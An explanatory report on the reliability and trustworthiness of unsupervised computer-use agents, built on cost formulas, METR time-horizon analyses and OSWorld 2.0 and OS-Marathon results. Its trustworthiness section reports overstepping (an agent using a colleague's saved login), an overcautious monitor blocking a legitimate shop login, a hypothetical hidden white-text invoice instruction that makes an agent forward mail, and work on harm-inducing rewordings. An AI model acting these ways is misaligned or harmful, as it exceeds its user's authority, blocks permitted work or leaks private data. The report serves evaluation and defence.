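# Reliability and trustworthiness as conditions for wide use of unsupervised computer-use agents

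## What is a computer-use agent, and what does it mean to leave one unsupervised?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating software through the screen, keyboard, mouse, browser or command line. It opens the web page, fills in the form and presses the button itself, whereas a chatbot produces text for a person to act on. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) describes agents that click, type and move between applications to help with tasks such as finding the relevant details in a patient's record and entering them in an insurer's portal after a clinician recommends an MRI scan.

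People who forecast AI progress often claim that users will widely leave such agents to work alone once the agents finish tasks consistently and with few errors, and once users can trust them with accounts and data while somebody else is trying to misuse them.

### One task, step by step

Consider an employee who comes back from a trip and types "file my expenses for Lisbon". Two pieces of software handle the request. A model, which takes in text and images, chooses what to do next. The harness, which is the software around the model, gives it tools, memory and permissions and runs its loop of steps:

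1. The harness takes a screenshot and passes it to the model together with the request.
2. The model chooses one action, such as a click on the search box of the employee's mailbox.
3. The harness performs the click.
4. The harness takes a fresh screenshot, and the model uses it to check the result and choose the next action.

The agent repeats this cycle perhaps fifty times as it finds the hotel invoice, downloads it, reads the total, opens the company's expense system, types the amount, picks a category, attaches the file and submits the claim.

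*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides a computer-use agent into perception, decision and execution, and writes the agent as a policy, π(a_t | h_t, o_t, g, c). The policy is a rule for choosing the action a_t at step t, given the agent's internal state h_t (what it has retained of the run so far), its latest observation o_t, the user's goal g and a set of constraints c. In the expense example, g is a submitted claim, and c might include "only this trip" and "nothing from the minibar". The observation is always partial. The expense system may have logged the employee out a moment ago, or a pop-up may appear between the screenshot and the click, so the click lands on the wrong thing.

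The agent in this example works through the graphical interface, meaning the buttons, menus and text fields that a person sees. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) explains that a model is trained to work this way so that it doesn't need an API (application programming interface), the channel through which one program sends requests directly to another. Many company portals don't offer outsiders an API.

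The job is much shorter when an API or a command line is available. One command can gather and rename all the receipts, and one API request can create the whole claim. According to Chen and colleagues, clicks work almost anywhere but depend on exact coordinates and timing. Commands are more efficient and often leave a better log, but each one carries more authority, so a mistake can do more damage. A stray click might pick the wrong expense category, while a faulty command might empty the receipts folder. Some clicks are just as final as a command, though, such as a click on "delete account".

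Most recent agents mix the two. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, had a text browser, a graphical browser and a command-line terminal on one virtual machine (Lee, *ChatGPT Agent*, 2025). In *Computer Use* (2025), a post from his research group at Ohio State University, Yu Su counts clicks, API calls and commands all as computer use because he considers competent action in the digital world the core idea and the style of interaction secondary.

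Whatever route it takes, the agent needs access to the employee's mailbox, some files and a logged-in session in the expense system to file the claim. It would also need a means of payment to book the next trip. Chen and colleagues observe that a mistake in a chat often stays on the page as text, but in live software the same mistake can delete a file, leak a secret or make an unintended transfer. The access the agent needs to be useful also makes it dangerous. For example, the mailbox that holds the hotel invoice probably also holds password-reset messages and private correspondence.

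### Four degrees of supervision

A person can supervise this work more or less closely. The closest supervision is to watch each step and intervene when something looks wrong. With looser supervision, the agent asks the user to confirm only selected actions, such as submitting the claim, before taking them. These requests are called approval prompts. An even looser option is to review only the finished result, and in some cases nobody reviews anything.

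The table below compares how much of an employee's time twenty expense claims take, using figures invented for illustration. A claim takes twelve minutes by hand, and the agent works at the same speed. The agent asks for approval four times per claim, and each prompt takes the employee ninety seconds, including the time to recall what the agent was doing. Checking a finished claim takes two minutes.

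| Arrangement | What the person does | Person's time |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | Fills in every claim | 240 minutes |
| Watching each step | Follows the agent's screen throughout | 240 minutes |
| Approving selected actions | Answers four prompts per claim | 120 minutes |
| Reviewing the result | Checks each finished claim | 40 minutes |
| No review | Nothing | 0 minutes |

Fewer or quicker prompts would narrow the gap between the time a person spends approving an agent's actions and the time spent reviewing its results. But when the person is needed matters as much as how long they spend. An agent that stops for approval overnight waits until someone wakes up, and a person who has to watch can watch only one agent. A person who reviews results can do so at any convenient time, for many agents. Most of the labour saving therefore comes from reviewing only the result or not reviewing at all.

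Both of these rely on unsupervised runs, which are stretches of work in which no person watches or approves the agent's steps before they take effect. A run that someone reviews only afterwards is still unsupervised, because the review comes too late to stop anything irreversible. For example, an employee can correct a claim that is still a draft but cannot recall a payment that has gone to the wrong account. An agent that asks for approval can also run unsupervised between prompts.

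### From a walled-off demo to agents on sale

Vendors have loosened supervision in stages. Anthropic released its "computer use" feature as a beta in October 2024. Furze (2026) recalls in *Computer Using AI is Solved* that it ran only inside a virtual computer, with a limited browser and a few walled-off applications such as LibreOffice.

OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, an agent that used its own browser. OpenAI released it as a research preview to Pro subscribers in the United States (OpenAI, *Introducing Operator*, 2025), who paid $200 a month (Willison, *Introducing Operator*, 2025). Willison found the interface very similar to Anthropic's. All the demos covered things that people could already do easily without an agent, such as buying concert tickets, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025).

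OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT agent in July 2025. A year later it launched ChatGPT Work. *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Work, an AI tool capable of handling workloads* (Hale, 2026) presents it as a tool for jobs in finance, data analytics and engineering. By September 2026 Furze, a writer and consultant, was calling computer use solved "for the most part", based on Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. His evidence is a few simple examples, most of them from writing his article. They show that the agents can do such tasks, but not how often they fail.

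By October 2026, several companies were offering agents that stay on all day. The Indian Express's *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal AI agent* lists Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots, Google's Gemini Spark and Anthropic's Claude Duet. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*, Duet runs on its own computer in the cloud and keeps working after the user closes the app. It can connect to more than 6,000 apps and plugins, including Gmail, Slack and accounting software.

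Duet's rules sort actions by how much harm they could do:

- The user must approve messages, payments, signatures and deletions.
- Anthropic bars trading in securities and moving money between accounts, even if the user approves.
- For other actions, approval comes from a classifier, a program that judges whether the action is acceptable.

Because a classifier is not a person, much of Duet's work is unsupervised in the terms above, though it stops at the steps that are hardest to undo. It never sees passwords directly, and it pays with a virtual card. Anthropic has kept the release small. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background* reports a waitlist for individual subscribers in the United States. It also reports a warning that Duet can misjudge urgency and miss updates between its checks.

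Google set roughly the same limits a month later. Its Gemini app for Mac now operates desktop programs in a background window with a live preview, and pauses for logins, payments and sensitive actions, according to Appleosophy's *Google’s Gemini App for Mac Can Now Control Desktop Apps*. OpenAI lets customers decide more, at least in healthcare, where organisations can configure approvals and access and keep audit logs.

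### Two conditions

This report examines the claim that agents must be reliable and trustworthy before users and vendors will move that line, and that people are waiting for these two conditions rather than for changes in price, habit or law.

Reliability means completing the same kind of task correctly and repeatedly, with few errors and no severe ones, when nobody is attacking. Repetition is essential because an agent can succeed at a task once and then fail at the identical task with the identical model, as Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*. They investigate randomness during execution, ambiguity in the request and variation in the agent's behaviour as causes. Rabanser and colleagues, in a 2026 paper summarised in arachnemag's *AI's Reliability Gap*, take a broader view, asking whether a system gives the same result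 under the same conditions, whether it degrades gracefully when conditions change, whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail, and how severe its failures are.

Reliability failures are accidents that happen with some frequency. If one claim in a hundred contains a wrong amount, a company that files a thousand claims can expect about ten wrong ones. It can estimate the cost of those ten and compare it with the labour saved.

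Trustworthiness here means acting only for the user and within the authority given, even when others try to misuse the agent. The main worry is an adversary who searches for inputs that make the agent fail. One method is prompt injection, which places instructions in content the agent reads so that it follows them as if they came from its user. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100), and can reuse a successful attack on other people who use the same agent. A low failure rate in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe under attack.

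An agent can also exceed its authority with no attacker present. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026) found in *Just Do It!?* that computer-use agents consistently show "blind goal-directedness", a bias towards pursuing a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. In the expense example, such an agent might find the employee's login locked and file the claim through a colleague's saved login.

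Reliability and trustworthiness can overlap. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes a method for rewording ordinary instructions so that they stay realistic and harmless but are more likely to lead an agent to cause harm. The method worked across leading agents. The resulting harm is a reliability problem if the agent misread the screen, and also a trustworthiness problem if it did something the user had never authorised.

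Still, an agent can satisfy one condition and fail the other. ChatGPT agent was heavily guarded but unreliable when Lee tested it in July 2025. He asked it to put sixteen grocery items in an online basket. A security monitor blocked the shop's login page because the page belonged to the shop's parent company and the monitor classified it as irrelevant to the request. Lee had to step in before the agent could continue, and it still left out the onions. Nobody attacked the agent, so the test does not show whether its safeguards would have withstood an attack.

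The reverse case would be an agent that files a thousand expense claims without error. The next hotel invoice contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the latest messages in the mailbox to an outside address, and the agent does so. Its perfect record up to that point gave no warning of this.

### Where the claim comes from

In *AI Timelines*, a written debate from November 2023, Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch argued over when AI could do 99% of the jobs then done fully remotely. Cotra's median estimate was 13 years, Kokotajlo's was 4 and Erdil's was 40. Cotra expected a longer wait than Kokotajlo partly because she thought language models had weak adversarial robustness, meaning that they behaved erratically on very strange or hostile inputs. She compared them with self-driving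 cars, whose vision systems had seemed good enough years earlier except in rare and adversarial situations, and which then needed bigger models and a lot of tinkering.

Kokotajlo answered that this was not so important, because an AI could make errors as long as it noticed them and recovered. Cotra agreed, but they disagreed about whether it would take more than four years. Kokotajlo's answer is strongest for work such as programming, where a failed test exposes the error and the programmer can undo the change. It is weaker for an agent with access to email and a payment card, because some of its errors cannot be undone.

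The claim took its present form about a year later, in the comments on *AI Timelines*. Cotra wrote there that many sceptics, including Lee, had told her that real-world effects would arrive much later than forecasters expected, because AI systems were "too unreliable and risky" for people to use. She had once been more dismissive of this argument. She had also expected a product that could book flights and shop for simple goods well enough for her to use it before AI could do programming tasks of an hour or more. The programming came first, and she passed on the sceptics' argument as an explanation.

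In a 2025 conversation with Cotra, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that how much harm errors do explains much of where agents work well and where they don't. An agent that researches and writes a report is more useful than one that shops, because a flawed report does less harm than a wrong purchase. He also wanted researchers to measure reliability separately from capability.

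In the same year, Su wrote that many uses of autonomous agents need end-to-end success of about 95% or more, while the agents of the time scored 30–60% on academic benchmarks made up mostly of simple tasks. The 95% threshold was a rule of thumb for which he offered no derivation, and he said that the required rate varies a lot by use. He advised developers to begin with tedious jobs where little can go wrong. He also wrote that research on agent security was far behind deployment. His benchmark figures are now out of date, and in April 2026 Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues wrote that agents surpass people in some cases.

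Vendors now talk in similar terms. Two OpenAI product leads stressed Astra's better resistance to prompt injection and the small but crucial difference between 97% and 99% reliability, in a podcast that Z Potentials wrote up in Chinese as *深度｜a16z对谈OpenAI产品负责人* (2026). They were talking about their own company's product, but going from 97% to 99% does remove two of every three failures. At Su's 95%, an agent that files twenty claims a week gets about one wrong every week. Whether a company can accept that depends on what a wrong claim costs and who catches it.

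## How few errors must an agent make before it can be left alone?

The required success rate depends on what an uncaught failure costs and how much it costs to look for one. Suppose an agent has just filed an expense claim, and the employee can either check the claim or trust it. Four quantities matter:

- p is the agent's success rate on this kind of task.
- q is the share of failures that a check would catch.
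- L is the loss from an uncaught failure, on top of what it would cost to fix a caught one.
- k is the cost of checking.

The employee pays k for every check. The check saves L only when the agent has failed, which happens with probability 1 − p, and the employee notices, which happens with probability q. So the average saving from a check is (1 − p) × q × L, and skipping it pays when

(1 − p) × q × L < k, or equivalently p > 1 − k / (q × L).

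The table shows the success rate an agent needs when a check costs $5.

| Loss from an uncaught failure | Check catches every failure | Check catches half |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 75% | 50% |
| $200 | 97.5% | 95% |
| $5,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The required reliability is lower in the right-hand column because the employee loses less by skipping a poor check, not because the agent is any safer.

The formula also shows what common rules of thumb assume. Su's threshold of about 95% is the break-even point when an uncaught failure costs twenty times as much as a check that catches everything. In a January note, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, said automation becomes worthwhile at a success rate of 98% or more for tasks where reliability is critical and checking is hard. That corresponds to an uncaught failure costing at least fifty times as much as a check.

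A single success rate doesn't distinguish minor failures from serious ones. Suppose an agent puts 3% of claims in the wrong category, which costs $20 each to fix, and sends $20,000 to the wrong account on one claim in 2,000. The category errors cost an average of 60 cents per claim, and the misdirected payments cost $10. Spending $5 to check each claim is worthwhile if the check catches both kinds of error. If the agent could no longer make payments, the employee could stop checking, even though the success rate would still be about 97%.

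### Actions that nobody can undo

When an employee can undo an error, L is mostly the time the repair takes. L grows if the error goes unnoticed for long, for example if a wrong total ends up in the annual accounts. Errors in many office tasks can be undone, so an agent can do these tasks unsupervised at a fairly modest success rate.

If an action is irreversible, L is the full amount of the harm, and q is close to zero because a later check is nearly useless. Under the formula, that check isn't worth doing, but this doesn't mean that the agent should be left alone. The remaining options are to have someone approve the action in advance, to accept the risk, or not to use the agent. Accepting the risk makes sense only if the agent's work is worth more than the expected loss, (1 − p) × L. For example, if an agent saves $12 of labour on each payment and a failure loses $5,000, it breaks even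 at a success rate of 99.76%.

A user can apply this reasoning to each action separately. An agent might sort receipts and fill in forms unsupervised but wait for approval before paying. Claude Duet's rules work roughly this way.

### Errors over many steps

Long tasks give an agent more chances to fail. Suppose a task has n steps, and at each step the agent has a probability e of making an error that it never repairs. If one such error ruins the task and the errors are independent, the agent succeeds with probability

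(1 − e)^n.

If an agent completes a 318-step task 20.6% of the time (figures from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark covered in the next section), solving 0.206 = (1 − e)^318 gives an error rate e of about 0.5% per step, or one unrecovered error in 200 steps. To complete the same task 97.5% of the time, the agent could make only about one unrecovered error in 12,600 steps, and to reach 99.9%, about one in 318,000.

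An agent doesn't have to avoid every mistake, though, because it can notice a wrong click and go back. If it catches and repairs a share r of its errors, then

e = (1 − r) × the raw error rate.

An agent that makes one error every 50 steps and corrects 75% of its errors leaves one uncorrected every 200 steps. To leave only one every 12,600 steps at the same error rate, it must correct 99.6% of them. It could also reach that target by making fewer errors, or by making fewer and correcting more of them.

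Even a few irreversible errors limit how much recovery can help, which qualifies Kokotajlo's argument in the 2023 debate. If 1% of the slips in this example are irreversible, the agent makes one permanent error in 5,000 steps. It would then succeed on a 318-step task about 94% of the time, assuming it recovered from every other slip.

The independence assumption is an approximation. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) points out that errors tend to cluster, since a confused agent usually stays confused. For a given average error rate, clustered errors ruin fewer runs than scattered ones, so the formula can underestimate how often an agent will complete a long task.

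One study ran ten open-source models on 396 tasks, with three repeats and two harnesses, for 23,392 runs in total. On software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 0.44 on tasks of two hours or more. On document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. These scores include partial credit, so they are higher than the rates of full completion. Task length matters much more for some kinds of work than for others, and in this study it mattered least for document processing, the kind closest to office paperwork.

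### METR's time horizon

The best-known measurements of how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer define length as the time a skilled human needs, instead of the number of steps. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it is predicted to complete 80% of the time.

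METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs the agent on each task six times. Then it fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls.

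An agent with a four-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks that take people four hours, so a user can't safely delegate every task shorter than that. The four hours describe the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent can work alone, and agents usually finish much faster than people do.

The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which limits what the results imply for expense claims. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other fields. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the models perceived screens poorly. The ratio may have changed since July 2025.

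### Ord's half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the METR results. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human-equivalent work, however far it has got. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. With a constant hazard, success decays like a radioactive isotope, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

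P(success) = 0.5^(t / T50).

This is the step formula with minutes of human time in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord took the formula's good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents were bad at recovering from their mistakes.

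The model also lets us calculate the horizon at any other success rate from the 50% horizon. The horizon at success rate p is ln(p) / ln(0.5) times as long, so the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of nearly five hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about four minutes.

When Ord wrote, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its measured 80% horizon was close to his prediction. Later models are a harder test of that prediction. The table uses METR's figures on its original suite. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) is the source for the o3 and GPT-5 figures.

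| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min |

The prediction was too high every time, and the error grew. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was more than twice GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer, so someone who needed four successes in five would have gained almost nothing from the newer model.

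The measurements are noisy. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 109 to 1,225 minutes. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and the estimate rose to 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. A member of METR's staff later put the 80% horizon at 42 minutes, for what he believed was the same model. Ord's ratio would give 103 minutes, so the gap between the predicted and reported 80% horizons remained with the larger suite.

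### Why the model overestimates the 80% horizon

The shape of METR's curve may explain part of the gap. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so METR doesn't estimate the 80% horizon separately from the 50% one. According to METR's January note, an agent that improves on the hardest tasks can get a lower 80% horizon, because its better results flatten the whole curve. The 27-minute figure might therefore understate how good Opus 4.5 was at short tasks.

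Another possibility is that the hazard really does fall as a task goes on. In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, whose shape parameter, κ, equals 1 when the hazard is constant and is below 1 when it declines. He found κ to be around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) and gave up his assumption of a constant hazard. With κ at 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 of the 50% horizon, or about 44 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the original suite. This is much closer to the measured 27 minutes than the 93 minutes that a constant hazard gives.

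But differences between tasks can produce the same pattern even if the hazard within each task is constant, as Ord noted in a footnote to his first paper. If half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 20 hours, the overall 50% horizon is 118 minutes. The constant-hazard model would put the 80% horizon at 38 minutes, but the true figure is 21 minutes, because hard tasks cause failures even when they are short. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is then 0.18, the same as GPT-5's.

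METR's data contain this kind of mixture. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take a person rises from 2 to 30 minutes. So an agent that succeeds about 80% of the time across that range could have an 80% horizon almost anywhere in it.

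*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), a November preprint, shows that METR's curve cannot be used to distinguish a declining hazard from a mixture of tasks, because a curve with β of 1 or less always fits a mixture of constant hazards. Zhao proposes looking at repeated runs instead. If every task has a constant hazard, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of an equally demanding two-hour task, so both one-hour runs should succeed as often as the single two-hour run. If hazards decline within tasks, a single run should have to be longer than two hours to match the success rate of the pair, and if hazards rise, it should have to be shorter.

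In METR's data, Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a declining hazard. For the five leading models on the original suite, comparisons between runs launched at different times pointed to a rising one. The evidence from the newer suite was weaker. Three of five models showed signs of a rising hazard, but none of ten did in a separate analysis of all pairs of runs that included only tasks with measured human times. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which can't be verified from these data. And an apparently rising hazard might only mean that difficulty for the agent grows faster than human time. Zhao's results are a good reason to doubt that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, but they don't establish whether the hazard stays constant or rises.

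If failures come mainly from certain hard tasks, a company can find the tasks its agent handles well and let it do those unsupervised, even if its average success rate is poor. If every task carries a similar risk per minute, the company has to keep tasks short or add checks. There is fairly strong evidence that the risk differs between tasks, which favours sorting them. But six successes out of six don't prove that a task is safe to delegate, since an agent with a true success rate of 90% would get that result more than half the time.

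### How little is known about high reliability

The choice of curve matters even more at the success rates that unsupervised work requires. For Opus 4.5, the 99% horizon is about four minutes assuming a constant hazard, but about 15 seconds on a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6. Ord reports that Hamilton's Weibull fit gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's type of curve does, though the two fit the data about equally well. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Its January note estimates that measuring one would require around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with faulty tasks making up far less than 1%.

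Even the 80% figure is disputed. Jonas Moss argued in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that METR's method describes a task of typical difficulty for its length. Random tasks include unusually hard ones, and accounting for them cuts the 80% horizon by roughly a factor of ten in Moss's model. METR's staff replied that their curve already reflects the spread in difficulty, because they fit it to all the tasks. For the model METR's staff took to be Opus 4.5, Moss's 80% horizon was about 110 minutes on a typical task and 5 minutes on a random one, compared with METR's estimate of 42 minutes.

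A statistician who works with METR agreed with Moss's definition but got results about twice as high as METR's. He suspected that Moss's estimate was low because it included tasks whose human times were guesses. Such guesses are common for long tasks. In the enlarged suite, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Results from real work are lower still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compares benchmark forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. In November 2026 he put the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, even though Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The tasks were research and engineering work at AI companies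 and may be harder to specify than an expense claim, but the gap shows how far a benchmark horizon can be from what users experience.

METR has begun to add less tidy tasks. On 20 November 2026 it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes longer, more open-ended tasks and that models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

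### People make mistakes too

An agent replaces a person who also makes errors. According to Epoch AI, people scored about 73% on the original OSWorld benchmark, a set of simple computer tasks that took them a median of about 112 seconds. That score doesn't measure accuracy in practised data entry. An employee who files the same form every month probably does much better than someone doing a task for the first time.

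People also struggle with long tasks. In METR's original data, as Ord reads them, people succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. If their risk of failure per minute were constant, their success rate would fall to about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%. This may be because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes, or because the data mix people of different ability. The absolute rates probably understate human reliability, because METR's participants often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

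A company that doesn't check the claims its employees process can compare the agent's failure rate directly with an employee's. If the agent saves $6 of labour per claim and an uncaught failure costs $200, the company saves money as long as the agent's failure rate is less than three percentage points above the employee's. If the employee gets 98% of claims right, the agent must get more than 95% right. If an uncaught failure costs $5,000, the margin is only 0.12 points, so the agent has to be almost as accurate as the employee.

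This comparison assumes that an agent's failures do as much harm as an employee's. But an employee's mistakes tend to vary from one claim to the next, while an agent that misreads one invoice from a hotel may misread every invoice from that hotel, for every employee who stays there.

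## How often do agents finish a task, and how often do they finish it every time?

By mid-2026 the best agents finished more than four in five short desktop tasks but only about one in five long office workflows. There is much less evidence on how consistently an agent finishes the same task. A typical benchmark runs each task once and reports a single accuracy figure, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*.

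### From two-minute tasks to two-hour workflows

The original OSWorld gives an agent a real desktop with programs such as LibreOffice, Chrome and Thunderbird. A task takes about 30 steps and rarely involves more than two applications. When the agent stops, a script checks the resulting files and settings and records a pass or a fail. A nearly finished task counts as a fail, so a score is the share of tasks the agent fully completed.

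In January 2025 OpenAI reported that the model behind Operator completed 38.1% of OSWorld tasks, compared with 22.0% for the best earlier system and 72.4% for people. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% by June 2026. That is 11 points above the human score, but the two aren't directly comparable because the model's score comes from OSWorld-Verified, a corrected edition of the test, and the human score comes from the original.

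XLANG Lab argues that such scores overstate what agents can do at work, and it built a harder test, OSWorld 2.0, with 108 workflows. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the original OSWorld. In one workflow, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a PDF guide and filling in an outdated portal. It must work out the right amount from messy receipts, trace the orders through a mailbox and a bank account, and copy the employee's details from an earlier report. A new email changes the task partway through. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to stop and ask.

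XLANG Lab runs its own copies of the email, banking and chat services to control what each agent encounters. A program with limited knowledge stands in for the user. After each run, the scoring software compares the final state with a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task on average. AI judges award about 12% of the points, for things like whether an email suits its context, and fixed checks award the rest. Full completion requires passing every checkpoint, while partial credit adds up those the agent passed.

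The table shows results from June 2026, with a limit of 500 steps per task. The first three agents could send several actions at once.

| Model | Full completion | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% |

Opus 4.8 earned all the points on about a fifth of the workflows, which means it averaged 43% of the points on the others. This partial credit is of little use in an unsupervised run. A claim with the right total and the wrong employee number might earn most of its points, but the company can't pay it until someone finds the wrong field.

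Partial credit is also a poor guide to full completion. GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Opus 4.7 but finished fewer workflows. OpenAI's figure of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra is partial credit on an offline version of OSWorld 2.0. It is only loosely comparable with the earlier partial-credit score of 54.8%, because the versions differ. It suggests that agents have improved since June, but it doesn't show how many workflows Astra finished. The 20.6% full-completion rate predates Astra, so the best rate may well be higher now.

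The June figure is also imprecise. With 108 tasks, the 95% confidence interval around 20.6% runs from about 14% to 29%. The average of 318 tool calls per task comes from a different model, Opus 4.7, taking one action at a time. Opus 4.8 averaged 482 calls in the setting where it scored 20.6%. Using 482, the formula from the previous section gives one unrecovered error in about 305 calls, rather than one in 200.

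Agents finished a smaller share of longer workflows. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 20–24% of those that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of the models that XLANG Lab compared by task length finished any that take more than 163 minutes. The new tasks are probably harder in ways besides length, because the same two models score roughly 80% on the original OSWorld, far above their rate on even the shorter workflows. XLANG Lab mostly attributes the failures to lost constraints, missed updates and skipped checks, rather than trouble with clicking or coding.

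Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects scores on OSWorld 2.0 to climb as they did on the original. In his newsletter, Import AI (2026), he puts the best scores on the original at about 30% in July 2025 and 75% in June 2026. Both figures are lower than those from OpenAI and XLANG Lab, but both sets show a gain of about 45 points, his over 11 months and theirs over 17.

Scores on new benchmarks tend to start low because the designers look for tasks that are hard for current agents. XLANG Lab, for instance, filtered its candidate tasks for complexity. The best score on GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November 2026, was 12%. Such scores show that agents still fail at demanding work, but not what share of ordinary office work they could take over.

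### Working through a stack of receipts

Much office work is simpler than an OSWorld 2.0 workflow but repetitive. *OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 such tasks, including entering a stack of receipts, grading a class's exam papers and filing an insurance claim from a folder of documents. Each task has a set-up phase, one round of work per item, and closing actions such as completing a summary and sending the form. People need roughly 50 to 200 steps per task.

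Wu and colleagues scored each agent at three levels. A field is a single entry, such as the amount on a receipt. An item is a whole receipt with every field right. A task is the complete job, including the closing actions. The table compares people with GPT-5.4, the best of the eight agents.

| Level | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | 68.3% | 88.4% |
| Items | 51.4% | 80.5% |
| Whole tasks | 11.5% | 82.6% |

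Every other agent finished less than 3% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 finished 16.2% of the tasks that took people up to 100 steps and 6.8% of the longer ones. In one insurance claim, it entered two of the five supporting documents, then moved on to the email to the insurer and never sent it.

In the human column, people scored higher on whole tasks than on items, which is odd because a task can be right only if every item in it is right. The two averages may weight long tasks differently. The five human evaluators, who had not worked on the benchmark, still finished about four tasks in five, so the tasks were feasible.

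Agents do better on short tasks, but splitting a long job into short ones is safer only if an error in one can't carry over into the next. Wu and colleagues gave each item in a long job to a fresh copy of a weaker agent based on GPT-5, and the share of correct items fell from 25.3% to 16.0%. All the copies worked on the same form, so when one made a mistake, the next started from the damaged form without detecting the error.

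Showing the agent how to do the work helped more. Wu and colleagues recorded a person handling a few items and gave the agent the relevant part of the recording at each step, which raised the share of correct items to 41.2%. An office that files the same form every week could easily make such a recording. The study did not test GPT-5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, so its scores may be well below what the newest agents can do.

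### Succeeding every time

The scores so far are all averages, which can hide differences in how consistently agents succeed. Suppose Agent A has a 60% chance of success on every task, while Agent B always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and always fails the rest. Both average 60%, but two measures distinguish them. Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, and pass@k is the probability that it succeeds in at least one. Both measures are averaged over the tasks.

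| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 60% | 60% |
| pass^5 | 7.8% | 60% |
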